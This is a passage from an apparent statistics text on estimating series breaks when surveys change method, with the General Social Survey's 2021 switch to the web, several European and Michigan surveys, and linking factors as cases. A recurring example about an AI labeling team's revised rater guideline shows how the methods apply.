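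The proposal does not mention a swap. It does call for dedicated interviewers and supervisors, so that the test won't take staff away from the official survey. That is a sensible precaution, but separate staffing is also one of the suspected causes of the earlier trial effect. The larger sample could detect a trial effect of 0.41 points within two months, but on its own it could not distinguish that effect from a mode effect.

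BLS also intends to revise the questionnaire during the parallel survey as problems emerge, so only data collected after the last revision would measure the break for the final version. A swap would be fairly easy to add at that point because the plan already moves the extra households into the official survey in the third year. Before that move, the Census Bureau could interview them for a few months without the web option while the main sample starts using it.

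## The General Social Survey's move to the web: who answers and how they answer

The Current Population Survey ran its old and new procedures side by side for 18 months before switching. The General Social Survey (GSS) had no such overlap when the pandemic ended its face-to-face interviews in 2020. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the GSS since 1972 to track American opinion on subjects from religion to government spending. To keep answers comparable over time, it had avoided changing its questions and methods wherever it could.

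NORC had planned a round for 2020. Instead, from December 2020 to May 2021, it mailed people invitations to a web questionnaire and interviewed some of them by telephone. Nobody answered face-to-face, so there was no old arm to compare with the new one. NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021) shows how much else changed at the same time:

| | Earlier rounds | 2021 round |
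|---|---|---|
| First contact | Visit from an interviewer | Letter with a web link |
| Choice of respondent | Interviewer lists the adults in the household, then picks one at random | Household picks the adult with the most recent birthday |
| Questions | Interviewer reads them aloud | Respondent reads them on a screen |
| "Don't know" on opinion questions | Interviewer can record it | Not on the screen, though respondents can skip |
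| Response rate | Well above 50 percent | 17.4 percent |

NORC also edited many questions for the screen. It replaced "I" and "me", which had referred to the interviewer, with a more neutral "we", and it began asking people their sex, which interviewers had recorded by observation. The 4,032 respondents also differed from earlier samples. Before weighting, 12.3 percent identified as Black, compared with 16.4 percent in 2018. NORC weighted the results to match census figures on traits such as age, race and education, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

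In the same period, NORC re-interviewed people who had taken part in 2016 or 2018, also mostly on the web. Because the same people answered both times, differences in who responded should have little effect on the comparison. But they had answered face-to-face before the pandemic and on the web during it, so a change in their answers could come from the switch in mode or from the pandemic.

### Happiness falls by 12 points

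The happiness result is the hardest to interpret. In every round, the GSS asks people whether they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy". The Why Axis' *New data shows Americans more miserable than we've been in half a century* reported that the "very happy" share fell from 31 percent in 2018 to 19 percent in 2021, while the "not too happy" share rose from 13 to 24 percent. For half a century, the very happy had usually outnumbered the not too happy by about three to one.

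The pandemic could plausibly have made people less happy. But people may also admit to unhappiness more readily on a web form than to an interviewer in their home, and the 17 percent who replied to a letter may have been less happy to begin with. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that another NORC survey had already found unusually low happiness in May 2020, but 2,047 of that survey's 2,279 respondents answered on the web, so it doesn't settle whether the pandemic was the cause.

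Peltzman (2026), in *The happiness crash of 2020*, treats the fall as real and finds that most of it persisted through 2024. According to ProMarket's *Happiness Among Americans Plummeted During Covid. It Has Not Recovered Since* (2026), the share of very happy people averaged about 34 percent from 1972 to 2018 and 23.3 percent from 2021 to 2024. In Chicago Booth Review's *Will We Recover from the 'Happiness Crash'?* (2026), Peltzman stresses that the survey has asked "exactly the same question" since the 1970s. The wording is the same, but it is only one part of the instrument, and he does not mention the change of mode.

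His better argument is that happiness stayed low after interviewers returned in 2022. Its strength depends on how many people they interviewed and how differently people answer on the web.

### Mode effects and selection effects

A gap between web and face-to-face respondents mixes a mode effect (the same people answer differently) with a selection effect (different people answer). Suppose that 22 percent of web respondents say they are very happy, compared with 28 percent of face-to-face respondents. The 6-point gap is a sum:

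**gap = (web respondents' answers on the web − what they would have told an interviewer) + (what they would have told an interviewer − face-to-face respondents' answers)**

The first bracket is the mode effect among web respondents, and the second is the selection effect. Nobody knows what the web respondents would have told an interviewer, so many combinations fit:

| Web respondents who would have told an interviewer they were very happy (%) | Mode effect | Selection effect | Gap |
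|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 22 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 32 | −10 | +4 | −6 |

In the last row, people who choose the web are happier than those who choose an interview, but they admit to so much more unhappiness online than they would to an interviewer that they appear less happy.

In the 2021 round, 50.8 percent of web respondents were married, compared with 40.3 percent of telephone respondents. NORC leaves the explanation open, but few people would report a different marital status on the web than by telephone, so most of this gap is probably selection. Marital status is also linked to happiness. ProMarket reports that before the pandemic, the percentage of very happy people minus the percentage of not too happy people was more than 30 points higher among the married than the unmarried. A 10-point difference in the share of married respondents would therefore change this measure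 of happiness by about 3 points, even if everyone gave the same answer in both modes.

Analysts can adjust for marriage, age and other traits they have measured, but the choice of mode also depends on traits they haven't, such as how much someone enjoys company. Controlling for mode itself can add what statisticians call collider bias, as Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*. Suppose young people and people with good computer skills both tend to choose the web. A web respondent with poor computer skills probably had some other reason to choose it, such as being young. Youth and poor computer skills will then seem to go together among web respondents, even if they are unrelated in the population.

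The same confusion would arise if a developer let raters choose between an old labeling form and a new one. Raters who chose the new form might already be less cautious than the rest, and anyone comparing the two groups would mistake that difference for an effect of the form.

### The 2022 experiment

For the next round, NORC brought back face-to-face interviews and randomly assigned households to one of two sequences. In the face-to-face-first arm, interviewers visited households, and NORC then invited all nonrespondents to answer on the web. In the web-first arm, NORC mailed households an invitation to answer on the web, then sent interviewers to about 20 percent of those that had not responded. Interviewers could offer a telephone interview in either arm. NORC chose this design to connect the 2018 and 2021 rounds with future ones and to control costs.

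Wells, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*, report how people ended up responding:

| | Web-first | Face-to-face-first |
|---|---|---|
| Households sampled | 11,168 | 3,844 |
| Completed interviews | 2,004 | 1,540 |
| Web | 60% | 28% |
| Face-to-face | 31% | 62% |
| Telephone | 5% | 7% |
| More than one mode | 4% | 3% |
| Weighted response rate | 50.8% | 49.9% |

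Researchers compared the arms on 177 attitude questions with a total of 614 possible answers. In the first comparison, they left out people who responded only after the follow-up in the other mode. About 30 percent of the answers differed significantly between the arms. Half of the differences were within 3 percentage points, but many questions had differences above 10 points. Respondents in the web-first arm were also more likely to be white, married and college-educated.

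Once the follow-up was included, 83 percent of the differences were within 3 points and fewer than 4 percent were statistically significant, compared with the 5 percent or so that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. The only demographic difference that remained was a larger share of households with three or more adults in the web-first arm. Wells and colleagues conclude that the order of the modes makes little difference to the results. An interview cost about 50 percent more in the face-to-face-first arm.

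### Why the two arms agree

This is good evidence for choosing the order of modes. It is much weaker evidence on whether the 2022 results are comparable with those from 2018, because both arms mixed modes and neither followed the old procedure from start to finish.

The two mixtures were also more alike than the table suggests. NORC followed up only about one in five of the households that ignored the web invitation, so each household it reached that way counts about five times in the weighted results. This weighting turns a raw response rate of 18 percent (2,004 interviews from 11,168 households) into one of 50.8 percent. By a rough calculation, it also reduces the web's share of the web-first arm from 60 percent to about a quarter, close to the 28 percent in the other arm. The exact figure depends on NORC's other adjustments.

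Suppose a question has a mode effect of 12 points for everyone and there are no selection effects. An arm with 25 percent of its weight from the web would differ by about 3 points from a survey conducted entirely by interviewers, and an arm with 28 percent would differ by about 3.4. The gap between the arms would be less than half a point, far too small to detect, although both would have moved by 3 points or more since 2018. The arms can therefore agree closely even when both have a large bias.

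Even a sizable gap could go undetected. For an answer that half of the respondents choose, the difference between the two samples has a standard error of about 1.7 points before adjusting for clustering and weights, so a true gap of 3 points would usually not be statistically significant. Many GSS questions go to only some of the respondents, which weakens the test further.

The earlier comparison, without the follow-up, is more useful for judging the 2021 round. Because NORC assigned households at random, the differences reflect the combined mode and selection effects of relying mainly on the web instead of on interviewers. That change is close to the one between the 2018 and 2021 procedures, and it affected 30 percent of the answers. The bridge is still imperfect because NORC struggled to recruit interviewers in some areas and moved on to the web invitation sooner there, which made the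 face-to-face stage weaker than in earlier rounds. Using the result for 2021 also depends on the fourth premise of a parallel run, that the break was the same a year earlier.

A cleaner bridge would have had a third arm that followed the 2018 procedure throughout, with no web option. That arm would have been the most expensive, and NORC was short of interviewers at the time.

The 2024 round repeated the experiment between April and December. The dataset's entry for *modesequence*, the variable that records each household's assignment, lists 1,798 interviews in the web-first arm and 1,511 in the other. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, a revised version of the report by Wells and colleagues includes the new results, and its conclusions have not changed. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) describes the estimates from the two sequences as "equivalent". The repetition makes it less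 likely that the 2022 agreement was due to chance, but the experiment again had no arm without the web. NORC still advises researchers that changes since 2018 may come from the new methods.

### Which questions are sensitive

NORC also checked 163 variables for signs that people answer differently in different modes, and reported the results in a May 2023 note, *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS*. The analysts estimated how the frequency of each possible answer varied with mode after adjusting for demographic traits and the assigned sequence. They listed 23 variables as likely to be sensitive to mode and another 21 as needing further investigation.

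Some of the differences have an obvious cause. When the GSS asks about the ideal number of children, the web form displays the answer "as many as you want", while an interviewer records it only if the respondent volunteers it. Other differences are harder to explain. On several questions about government spending, web respondents chose "too much" or "too little" more often and the neutral answer less often. They also expressed less confidence in education, medicine and Congress, and reported less religious activity.

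However, web respondents were more likely to say they had voted. If people exaggerate their civic virtues to please an interviewer, a mode effect should make web respondents less likely to report voting, so this difference looks more like selection. NORC warns that none of the differences are true mode effects, because a respondent's mode also depended on the timing of the offers, the follow-up and the incentives.

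The list is still useful for reading trends. ProMarket reports that the balance of strong over weak confidence fell by 13 to 15 points for both schools and medical institutions between the 2012–2018 rounds and the 2022 and 2024 rounds. NORC's note flags both questions, and web answers to them lean toward lower confidence, so the new mode may account for part of the fall. Confidence in the Supreme Court fell by 30.3 points on a question that NORC rates as less likely to be sensitive.

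The note also lists happiness in the less sensitive group, but the analysts flagged a variable only if a difference was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With about 1,600 interviews in each main mode, the standard error of a gap in the share of very happy people is at least 1.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a true gap of 3 or 4 points.

The 2026 preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* provides separate weights for respondents interviewed face-to-face or by telephone and for those who answered on the web, so that each group matches the full sample on demographic traits. It then compares both groups' answers in 2022 and 2024 with those from the 2016–2018 rounds. The interviewed group was closer to the earlier results on 70 percent of 143 attitude items, and the web group was closer on the rest.

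If mode made no difference and the two groups were otherwise alike, each should have been closer about half the time. The preprint gives some reason to suspect that the switch to the web disrupted trends on particular questions. But respondents partly chose their mode, by ignoring a letter or turning an interviewer away, and demographic weights do not remove the differences that led to those choices. NORC advises against analyzing a single mode alone.

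Being close to an earlier result also doesn't make a new result accurate. Suppose true support for a policy rose from 40 percent in 2018 to 50 percent in 2022. Interviews that showed 42 percent would be closer to the earlier result than a web survey that showed 49 percent, but much further from the truth. A small change since 2018 also doesn't prove that a method's bias has stayed the same, because a change in opinion could have offset a change in bias.

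### Small effects and large trends

Experiments that randomly assign people to a mode give a better idea of how large mode effects usually are. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026) reviews 90 such experiments and close equivalents from 1967 to 2024, with 4,113 estimates for 3,545 variables. Most effects were below 0.2 standard deviations. Larger ones were more common for sensitive subjects, such as sexual behavior. They were also more common when the modes differed in how involved an interviewer was or in whether people heard or read the questions, both of which change when a survey moves from face-to-face interviews to the web.

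An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small by the conventions of psychology, but not for someone reading a trend. When half of respondents choose an answer to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of this size is 10 points. The whole rise in the running example, from 50 to 60 percent cautious choices, is also 10 points.

The experiment by Wright and colleagues most closely matches the GSS's problem. The team recruited people aged 20 to 40 in England before assigning them to a web questionnaire, a video interview or an in-person interview. Because people agreed to take part before they knew the mode, it was unlikely to affect who joined. Of the 1,800 recruits, 1,692 took part, and the team adjusted for some remaining differences in gender, education and social grade. Web respondents reported lower life satisfaction, worse health and more financial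 difficulty than those interviewed in person. Few of the effects exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, and all were below 0.3.

The team also simulated how mode effects would change the relationships between variables in two British surveys that mix web and in-person responses. On average, the strength of a relationship changed by only 0.004 standard deviations. Mode effects are therefore much less of a concern for a researcher studying whether married people are happier than unmarried ones than for one studying whether happiness has fallen.

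### How much of the fall could come from the web

These figures allow a rough check on the happiness results. Peltzman measures net happiness, the percentage of people who are very happy minus the percentage who are not too happy. It fell 23 points, from 18 in 2018 to −5 in 2021. He puts the latest level at about 5, so about 13 points of the drop remain.

If "very happy" counts as 1, "pretty happy" as 0 and "not too happy" as −1, the average answer in 2018 was 0.18 and the standard deviation was 0.64. A mode effect of 0.2 standard deviations would lower net happiness by about 13 points, or by about 3 points in a round where only a quarter of the weight comes from the web. Two quite different histories then fit the same results:

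| Possible history | 2021: real fall | 2021: effect of the web | 2024: real fall | 2024: effect of the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large fall, then a partial recovery | 23 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| A smaller fall and no recovery | 10 | 13 | 10 | 3 |

In the second history, Americans were no happier in 2024 than in 2021, and the figures improved only because interviewers had returned. The NORC note is evidence against this version because its test would probably have detected a mode effect as large as 13 points, though selection could have hidden some of it.

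Both histories include a real and lasting fall, which is the core of Peltzman's claim. Even a mode effect of 0.3 standard deviations, larger than any in the English experiment, would explain only about 5 of the 13 points that remain, though it could explain 19 of the 23 points in 2021. The later rounds are therefore much better evidence of a decline than the 2021 figure. This calculation leaves out selection, which was probably a bigger problem in 2021, when about 17 percent responded, than in 2022, when the weighted response rate was about 50 percent.

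### Austria's switch

Austria's national social survey made a similar change and also had no parallel run. Penker, Eder and Hadler (2025), in *From Face-to-Face to Push-to-Web*, compare the face-to-face round of 2018 with those of 2023 and 2024, when people answered on the web or on paper. The response rate fell from 51 percent in 2018 to 28 percent in 2023, then rose to 41 percent in 2024, and people with less education became clearly underrepresented. In 2023 the survey chose respondents by birthday, as the GSS did in 2021, and the team had to discard 241 questionnaires because the wrong member of the household had filled them in.

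They followed six questions across the three rounds. People seemed to place themselves slightly higher in society in 2024 than in 2018, but this rise disappeared after adjustment for education and other traits, so it was probably a selection effect. Life satisfaction and self-rated health fell, and the adjustment made both declines larger because the web sample included too few people from less educated groups.

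A mode effect could still explain some of the remaining decline, because people tend to report better health and more satisfaction to an interviewer. Penker and colleagues suggest comparing trends on mode-sensitive questions with trends on other questions. If only answers to the mode-sensitive questions changed after the switch, the new mode is the more likely explanation. They consider a real decline plausible, given Austria's economic and social crises in those years, but the three rounds cannot show how much of the decline was real.

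## Estimating a break without an overlap

A series longer than Austria's three rounds gives analysts more data for estimating a break. If a figure follows a steady path for years and then departs from it just when the instrument changes, the size of the departure is an estimate of the break. Statisticians usually estimate it with a structural time-series model, which splits a series into components that behave differently over time.

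### A step that switches on

The model treats each result as a sum:

**observed value = trend + season + step × switch + error**

The switch is 0 in every round under the old instrument and 1 in every round under the new one, so the step is the series break. The season is a pattern that repeats each year, and annual series leave it out. The error covers sampling error and other short-lived disturbances. The trend has a level and a slope:

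**level this round = level last round + slope last round**

**slope this round = slope last round + a small random change**

The Kalman filter estimates these parts by working through the series in order. Before each round, it predicts the result from the current level, slope and season. It then revises its estimates using the difference between the actual result and the prediction, changing the most uncertain estimates the most. At the first round under the new instrument, there is no earlier information about the size of the step, so the filter attributes the whole difference to it. Later rounds show whether the series continues along its old slope at the new height, and the filter revises the step accordingly.

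Suppose the developer had labeled the bank of 1,000 response pairs every year from 2022, always under the old guideline, and the cautious share had been 38, 42, 46 and 50 percent. Assume for simplicity that the slope never changes. The model then predicts 54 percent for 2026. The result under the new guideline is 60 percent, so the estimated step is 6 points, the same as under double labeling.

The estimate is less precise, though. A round of 1,000 independent labels has a variance of about 2.5 (in squared percentage points). Extending a line through four rounds to a fifth gives a prediction with 1.5 times that variance, and the new round adds its own, so the total is (1.5 + 1) × 2.5 = 6.25. This gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for double labeling, and a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 10.9.

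If the 2027 result is 61 instead of the expected 64, the estimated slope falls from 4 to 3.7 points a year and the estimated step falls from 6 to 5.3 points. The estimate also depends on how steady the trend is. If the slope can change from year to year, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error in 2026 rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and the confidence interval includes zero.

### Nothing else may jump

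The method's identifying assumption is that raters' underlying judgments did not jump at the changeover. Suppose a chatbot's dangerous medical advice made headlines in early 2026, just as the new guideline came in, and raters became permanently more cautious by 5 points, while the guideline itself added only 1 point. The model would estimate a step of 6 points, because a lasting change in judgments and a lasting change of instrument look identical in the series. Adding later rounds would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the 5-point error.

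*A time series approach to estimate discontinuities due to a survey redesign* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2009) suggests using a related series whose instrument did not change, either to check the assumption or as an extra variable in the model. Suppose the chatbot's app has long asked users to pick between two responses, with no guideline, and the share of cautious picks also rose 5 points above its trend in 2026. Subtracting these 5 points from the 6 leaves a step of 1 point. The correction works only if the news affected users and raters equally and the app's screen stayed the same.

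### Eleven years of Dutch social life

Statistics Netherlands asked about social participation and environmental habits in face-to-face interviews until 2004, then moved these questions to a separate telephone survey. The new survey left out people without a listed number and ran only from September to November. The office could not afford a parallel run, so van den Brakel and Roels had to work with eight annual results from the old survey and three from the new one. The table gives some of their estimates in percentage points:

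| Answer | Rise from 2004 to 2005 | Estimated break | Standard error of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a circle of friends | 12.1 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Belongs to a sports club | 6.4 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Has contact with neighbors at least once a week | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Always separates chemical waste | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The estimated break is often close to the raw rise. Where it is larger, as for sports clubs, the difference reflects an underlying fall or sampling error under the model.

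Such a short series can give unstable estimates. When van den Brakel and Roels modeled each answer separately with data up to 2006, the estimated break for "always" separating chemical waste was 4.3 points. One more year of data reduced it to 1.9 and raised its standard error from 1.2 to 1.9, presumably because the new result made the trend look less steady. They got a smaller revision, from 4.3 to 3.1, by requiring the breaks for the five answers to add up to zero, as they must because the shares total 100 percent.

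People interviewed by telephone generally reported fuller social lives, which van den Brakel and Roels attribute mainly to selection. Most questions listed the most sociable answer first, but where the most isolated answer came first, fewer people chose it after the switch. This is evidence against a habit of picking the first option, but it doesn't rule out a mode effect, because people who wanted to seem sociable to an interviewer would have answered the same way.

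### Switching in stages

An organization can also introduce the new instrument gradually. The switch in the model then equals the share of results collected the new way, which rises to 1 as the rollout proceeds. A real change is unlikely to follow the same timetable, so it should be somewhat easier to distinguish from the break. Unlike the phase-in for a parallel run, this design does not assign people at random to the old or new procedure, and the model uses only the combined results.

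*Estimation of Discontinuities from the Introduction of Tablet Based Data Collection* (Smith, van den Brakel and Horsfield, 2024) describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics moved its International Passenger Survey, a survey of travelers at ports and airports, from paper forms to tablets. Interviewers switched one team at a time between September 2017 and April 2018, because the office thought that randomizing interviews or shifts would disrupt the fieldwork too much. Tablets accounted for 3 percent of visits by overseas residents in September, 41 percent in December and 100 percent in April.

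Before the rollout, the researchers added artificial breaks to past data to see how well the model recovered them. The table gives the approximate smallest break the model could detect, as a percentage of each figure:

| Measure | End of rollout | 4 months later | 10 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the UK by overseas residents | 7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Spending in the UK by overseas residents | 15 | 12 | 11 |
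| UK residents migrating abroad | 29 | 20 | 19 |
| Overseas residents migrating to the UK | 37 | 29 | 28 |

Waiting four months helped considerably, but another six added little. Even after all ten months, the model could have missed a 25% break in the number of people moving to the UK.

The simulations also showed that the estimate depends heavily on how the trend is modeled. When the artificial break was 283,000 visits, the model with a slowly changing slope estimated 295,000, while a model with a randomly moving level and no slope estimated 444,000. A standard statistical test had favored the model without a slope, so an analyst who relied on the test would have overstated the break by more than half.

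By the end of 2019, the estimated effect of the tablets was a drop of 234,000 a month in measured visits by overseas residents, with a standard error of 54,000. None of the other nine measures had a statistically significant break in this final analysis. But the rollout took place while Britain was preparing to leave the European Union, which was changing both travel and migration. The office decided not to adjust any series, partly because it had tested so many measures and partly because the estimates might include real effects of Brexit. The number of tests is a weak reason for overseas visits, since the final estimate is more than four standard errors from zero. Brexit is a better reason, because nobody could tell how much of the 234,000 was a real fall in visits.

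### A small overlap plus a model

Smith and colleagues recommend adding a small parallel run when the model alone would be too imprecise. The Dutch consumer confidence survey did this in 2017, when it replaced telephone interviews with a web questionnaire and telephoned people who did not respond. For three months, about 1,000 people a month answered under each design. Van den Brakel, Krieg and Smeets (2025), in *Estimating monthly indicators for Consumer Confidence using Structural Time Series Models*, used the gap between the designs, along with its standard error, as the filter's starting point for the step. The filter then revised it with data from before and after the changeover. These are the estimated breaks in the share of positive answers, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

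| Question | Parallel run alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy over the past 12 months | 11.4 (1.3) | 10.7 (3.0) | 11.2 (1.1) |
| Economy over the next 12 months | 16.8 (1.2) | 20.1 (3.3) | 17.2 (1.1) |
| Good time for major purchases | −4.7 (1.2) | −6.5 (1.8) | −5.1 (1.0) |

The combination is roughly an average that weights each estimate by 1 divided by its squared standard error. For the past 12 months, the run gets about 84 percent of the weight and the average is 11.3, close to the published 11.2. Most of the precision therefore comes from three months of overlap, even though the series goes back to 1986. The model alone was also unstable for about six months after the changeover.

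The large breaks in the economic questions probably came partly from the answer format. In the old questionnaire, people chose better, the same or worse before they were offered "a little" or "a lot". The new one offered "a little better" from the start, and many more people chose it. The question about major purchases kept its format and had a smaller break. A developer who adds "slightly better" to a preference scale could see a similar shift away from ties.

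Statistics Netherlands used an overlap to estimate the break in households' first interviews and a model to estimate it in the later ones when it redesigned the Dutch Labour Force Survey in 2021, as it had in 2010. The office planned to run both designs for three months, then introduce the new design in the later interviews one quarter at a time. But a lockdown stopped face-to-face interviews in early 2021, and real turning points in the job market could have coincided with the break. The office therefore kept running the old design until June, which extended the overlap to nine months.

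*Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign* (van den Brakel, 2022) reports that the new design raised the estimated number of unemployed people by 108,000 in the first interview, with a standard error of 15,000. The model's estimate of the break in the second interview changed substantially at first, then seemed to settle near 100,000 by December. Its similarity to the first-interview estimate makes it more believable, though the two breaks did not have to be equal.

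### The Michigan consumer survey

The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, a monthly measure of how Americans see the economy, moved from the telephone to the web in stages. The web's share of interviews was 25 percent in April 2024, 50 in May, 75 in June and 100 in July. The university had plenty of overlap, because it had already collected web interviews alongside the official telephone survey for more than seven years, as Hsu (2024), the survey's director, reports in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*. The dispute is about the university's decision not to adjust the index.

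In the University of Michigan's *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024), Hsu called the differences between the telephone and web versions of the index minor. Hsu's main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions. The method effects varied in size by question, so the university spread them over four months instead of calculating an adjustment for each question. Hsu said that no single adjustment would suit every user, but researchers can make their own because the university publishes the individual interviews.

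The economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated the effect of web interviews on the University of Michigan survey's index by comparing web and telephone respondents, with statistical controls for their characteristics. According to Ricottone's notes on their paper, *The effect of online interviews on the University of Michigan Survey*, they found that web interviews lowered the index by 8.9 points, with a standard error of 2.4. The effect was 18.7 points on the current conditions component and a statistically insignificant 2.6 points on the expectations component. They proposed adding the 8.9 points back to the published index.

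Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024) reports that the university's own analysis found a difference of 6.6 points. The two estimates are less than one standard error apart, so the two sides roughly agree on the size of the break.

The high correlation does not make an adjustment unnecessary, because correlation ignores differences in level. If every web result were exactly 9 points below the telephone result, the correlation would be 1. The phase-in spreads the 6.6-point break over four steps of about 1.7 points, each small enough to look like ordinary movement, but a comparison of March with July still includes all 6.6 points. The university's approach is reasonable for readers who follow monthly changes after July, but the critics have the better case for anyone comparing 2024 with earlier years. Hsu and Tedeschi both say that even with an adjustment,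 sentiment would be lower than economic conditions suggest.

For the survey's question about how people expected their income to change, the gap between telephone and web answers was not constant, so there is no single step to estimate. Between 22 and 29 percent of telephone respondents said their income would stay the same, while the share on the web varied from 18 to 62 percent. The correlation between the two versions was only 0.14, and Hsu advises users to read the trends before and after the switch separately.

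Another outside estimate uses related series. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) compares the Michigan index with five other measures, including other surveys and the tone of news and social media. It finds that the index was about 10 points too low just after the switch and 25 to 30 points too low by spring 2026. The early figure fits the other estimates, but a fixed step cannot explain the later growth in the gap, and the Chicago Fed doubts that the collection mode is the main cause. The method picks up anything peculiar to the Michigan survey, not only the mode change, so it becomes less reliable for estimating the break as time passes. It also depends heavily on Morning Consult, a competitor whose index accounts for 93 percent of the composite and whose chief economist told Axios that his own criticism of the switch might be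 slightly "self-serving".

### How many rounds a labeling team would need

For the bank of 1,000 pairs, the precision of the estimated step depends on the number of regular rounds on each side of the revision. These figures again assume independent labels, no season and a slope that never changes:

| Rounds before | Rounds after | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 |
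| 12 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.9 |

Matching the 1.2-point precision of double labeling would take about 14 rounds on each side of the break, or 28,000 labels instead of 2,000. A changing slope would make the estimate less precise, and establishing a seasonal pattern in monthly data would take several years of rounds. The simulations for the passenger survey used five years of monthly results.

Few labeling teams are likely to have such a series, because both their guidelines and their items change often. With only the 50 percent from 2025 and the 60 percent from 2026, the developer has no slope to extend and cannot estimate the step.

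## Joining the old and new series

In the running example, double labeling showed 54 percent cautious choices under the old guideline and 60 percent under the new one, an estimated series break of 6 points. To adjust earlier results, the developer needs a linking factor, a number that converts results from the old instrument to the scale of the new one. Adding 6 points to the 2025 result of 50 percent gives 56 percent. This is a backcast, an estimate of what an earlier round would have shown under the new instrument.

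New figures can also be converted to the old level. When Statistics Netherlands redesigned its Labour Force Survey in 2010, it expected to move to web interviews in 2012. Van den Brakel and colleagues explain that the office kept publishing at the old level until then, then moved to the new level and backcast the earlier years. The first redesign had raised estimated unemployment by 55,000 and the second lowered it by 2,000, so users saw one adjustment of 53,000 instead of two adjustments.

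### Adding, multiplying or changing the odds

There are three common kinds of linking factor. Write *old* and *new* for the two shares measured in the overlap, here 0.54 and 0.60, and *p* for the earlier share to convert:

- **additive:** p + (new − old), which here adds 6 points;
- **multiplicative:** p × (new / old), which here multiplies by 1.11;
- **log-odds:** turn p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply by the ratio of the new odds to the old odds, and turn the result back into a share. The odds here are 0.60/0.40 = 1.50 and 0.54/0.46 = 1.17, so the ratio is 1.28. (Multiplying odds is the same as adding to their logarithm, hence the name.)

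| Result under the old guideline (%) | Additive | Multiplicative | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 56 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| 95 | 101 | 105.6 | 96.0 |

The choice between an additive and a multiplicative backcast hardly matters for the 2025 total, because 50 is close to 54, the level at which the developer measured the break. It matters more for a category such as cooking questions, where raters might have preferred the cautious response only 5 percent of the time. There, the additive backcast is almost twice the multiplicative one. For a category at 95 percent, both methods give impossible results above 100 percent.

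The result of using a multiplicative factor also depends on which answer the developer counts. The less cautious share fell from 46 to 40 percent, a factor of 0.87. Multiplying the 95 percent of cooking labels that were less cautious by that factor gives 82.6 percent, which implies a cautious share of 17.4 percent instead of 5.6. The log-odds method gives a cautious share of 6.3 percent whichever answer the developer counts.

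Log-odds factors can produce extremely large adjustments, as van den Brakel and colleagues point out. If a new guideline raised a rare label from 1 to 3 percent, the same factor would raise a label at 50 percent to 75 percent. An alternative is to scale the additive shift by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no label, so that the shift shrinks near 0 and 100 percent. In the running example, this gives 6.1 percent for the cooking category, close to the log-odds result.

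Polivka and Miller recommend multiplicative factors for comparing US labor figures over long periods, since the level of a series may have been very different decades ago. However, these factors alter the size of past changes in percentage points. Multiplying by 1.11 turns a rise from 40 to 50 percent into a rise of 11.1 points, while an additive factor leaves it at 10.

To help with the choice, the developer can group the double-labeled pairs from the overlap by topic and check whether the shift is most consistent in points, as a ratio or in log-odds across topics with low and high cautious shares. For a rare label, 1,000 pairs may be too few to distinguish a constant ratio from a constant shift in log-odds, but they could easily rule out a shift from 5 to 11 percent.

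### One factor for everything

Even on the right scale, a single factor is right for every group only if the new instrument affects them all in the same way. Suppose the cautious share rose by 18 points on the 200 medical pairs in the bank and by 3 points on the other 800. The average rise is still 6 points, but a developer who added 6 points to the 2025 medical results would put them 12 points too low.

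The adjustment for the total can also be wrong if the mix of pairs changes. In an earlier bank with 40 percent medical pairs, the same effects would have produced a break of 9 points (0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 3). The 1994 factor for overall US unemployment has the same problem when the population's age mix changes.

Separate factors fix this but are less precise. A factor based on 200 pairs has about 2.2 times the standard error of one based on 1,000. Precision was a problem for the Dutch crime survey in 2008, when results for 25 police regions had to come from a parallel run of about 6,500 respondents, or some 260 per region. Van den Brakel and colleagues describe a compromise called small area estimation. For each region, a model predicts the result under one design from the result under the other, using the pattern across all regions. The final estimate combines this prediction with the region's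 own data, giving the prediction more weight where those data are sparse.

### How far back a factor applies

Most backcasts also rely on the fourth premise of a parallel run, that the break was the same at earlier dates. Van den Brakel and colleagues consider this often unrealistic over long periods. They give the example of European countries replacing their classification of businesses by industry. Most countries coded their business registers under both the old and new classifications for a year or two, then calculated what share of each old industry belonged in each new one. They had needed a new classification because the economy had changed, so shares from the changeover are a poor guide to the distant past.

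One remedy is to recode businesses from earlier samples under the new system. Another, used by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, is to shrink the adjustment exponentially going back in time. If a 6-point adjustment shrinks by a quarter with each earlier year, it is 4.5 points one year back and 3.4 points two years back.

Fading makes sense when the new rules cover something that used to be rare, such as chatbots that search the web. It is harder to justify for a fixed bank, where the items are the same every year. The guideline's effect could still have differed in earlier years if raters then understood the old guideline differently. If a repeat of the overlap in 2027 showed that the break had grown from 6 to 9 points, there would be little reason to trust 6 points for 2022.

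### An error that every year shares

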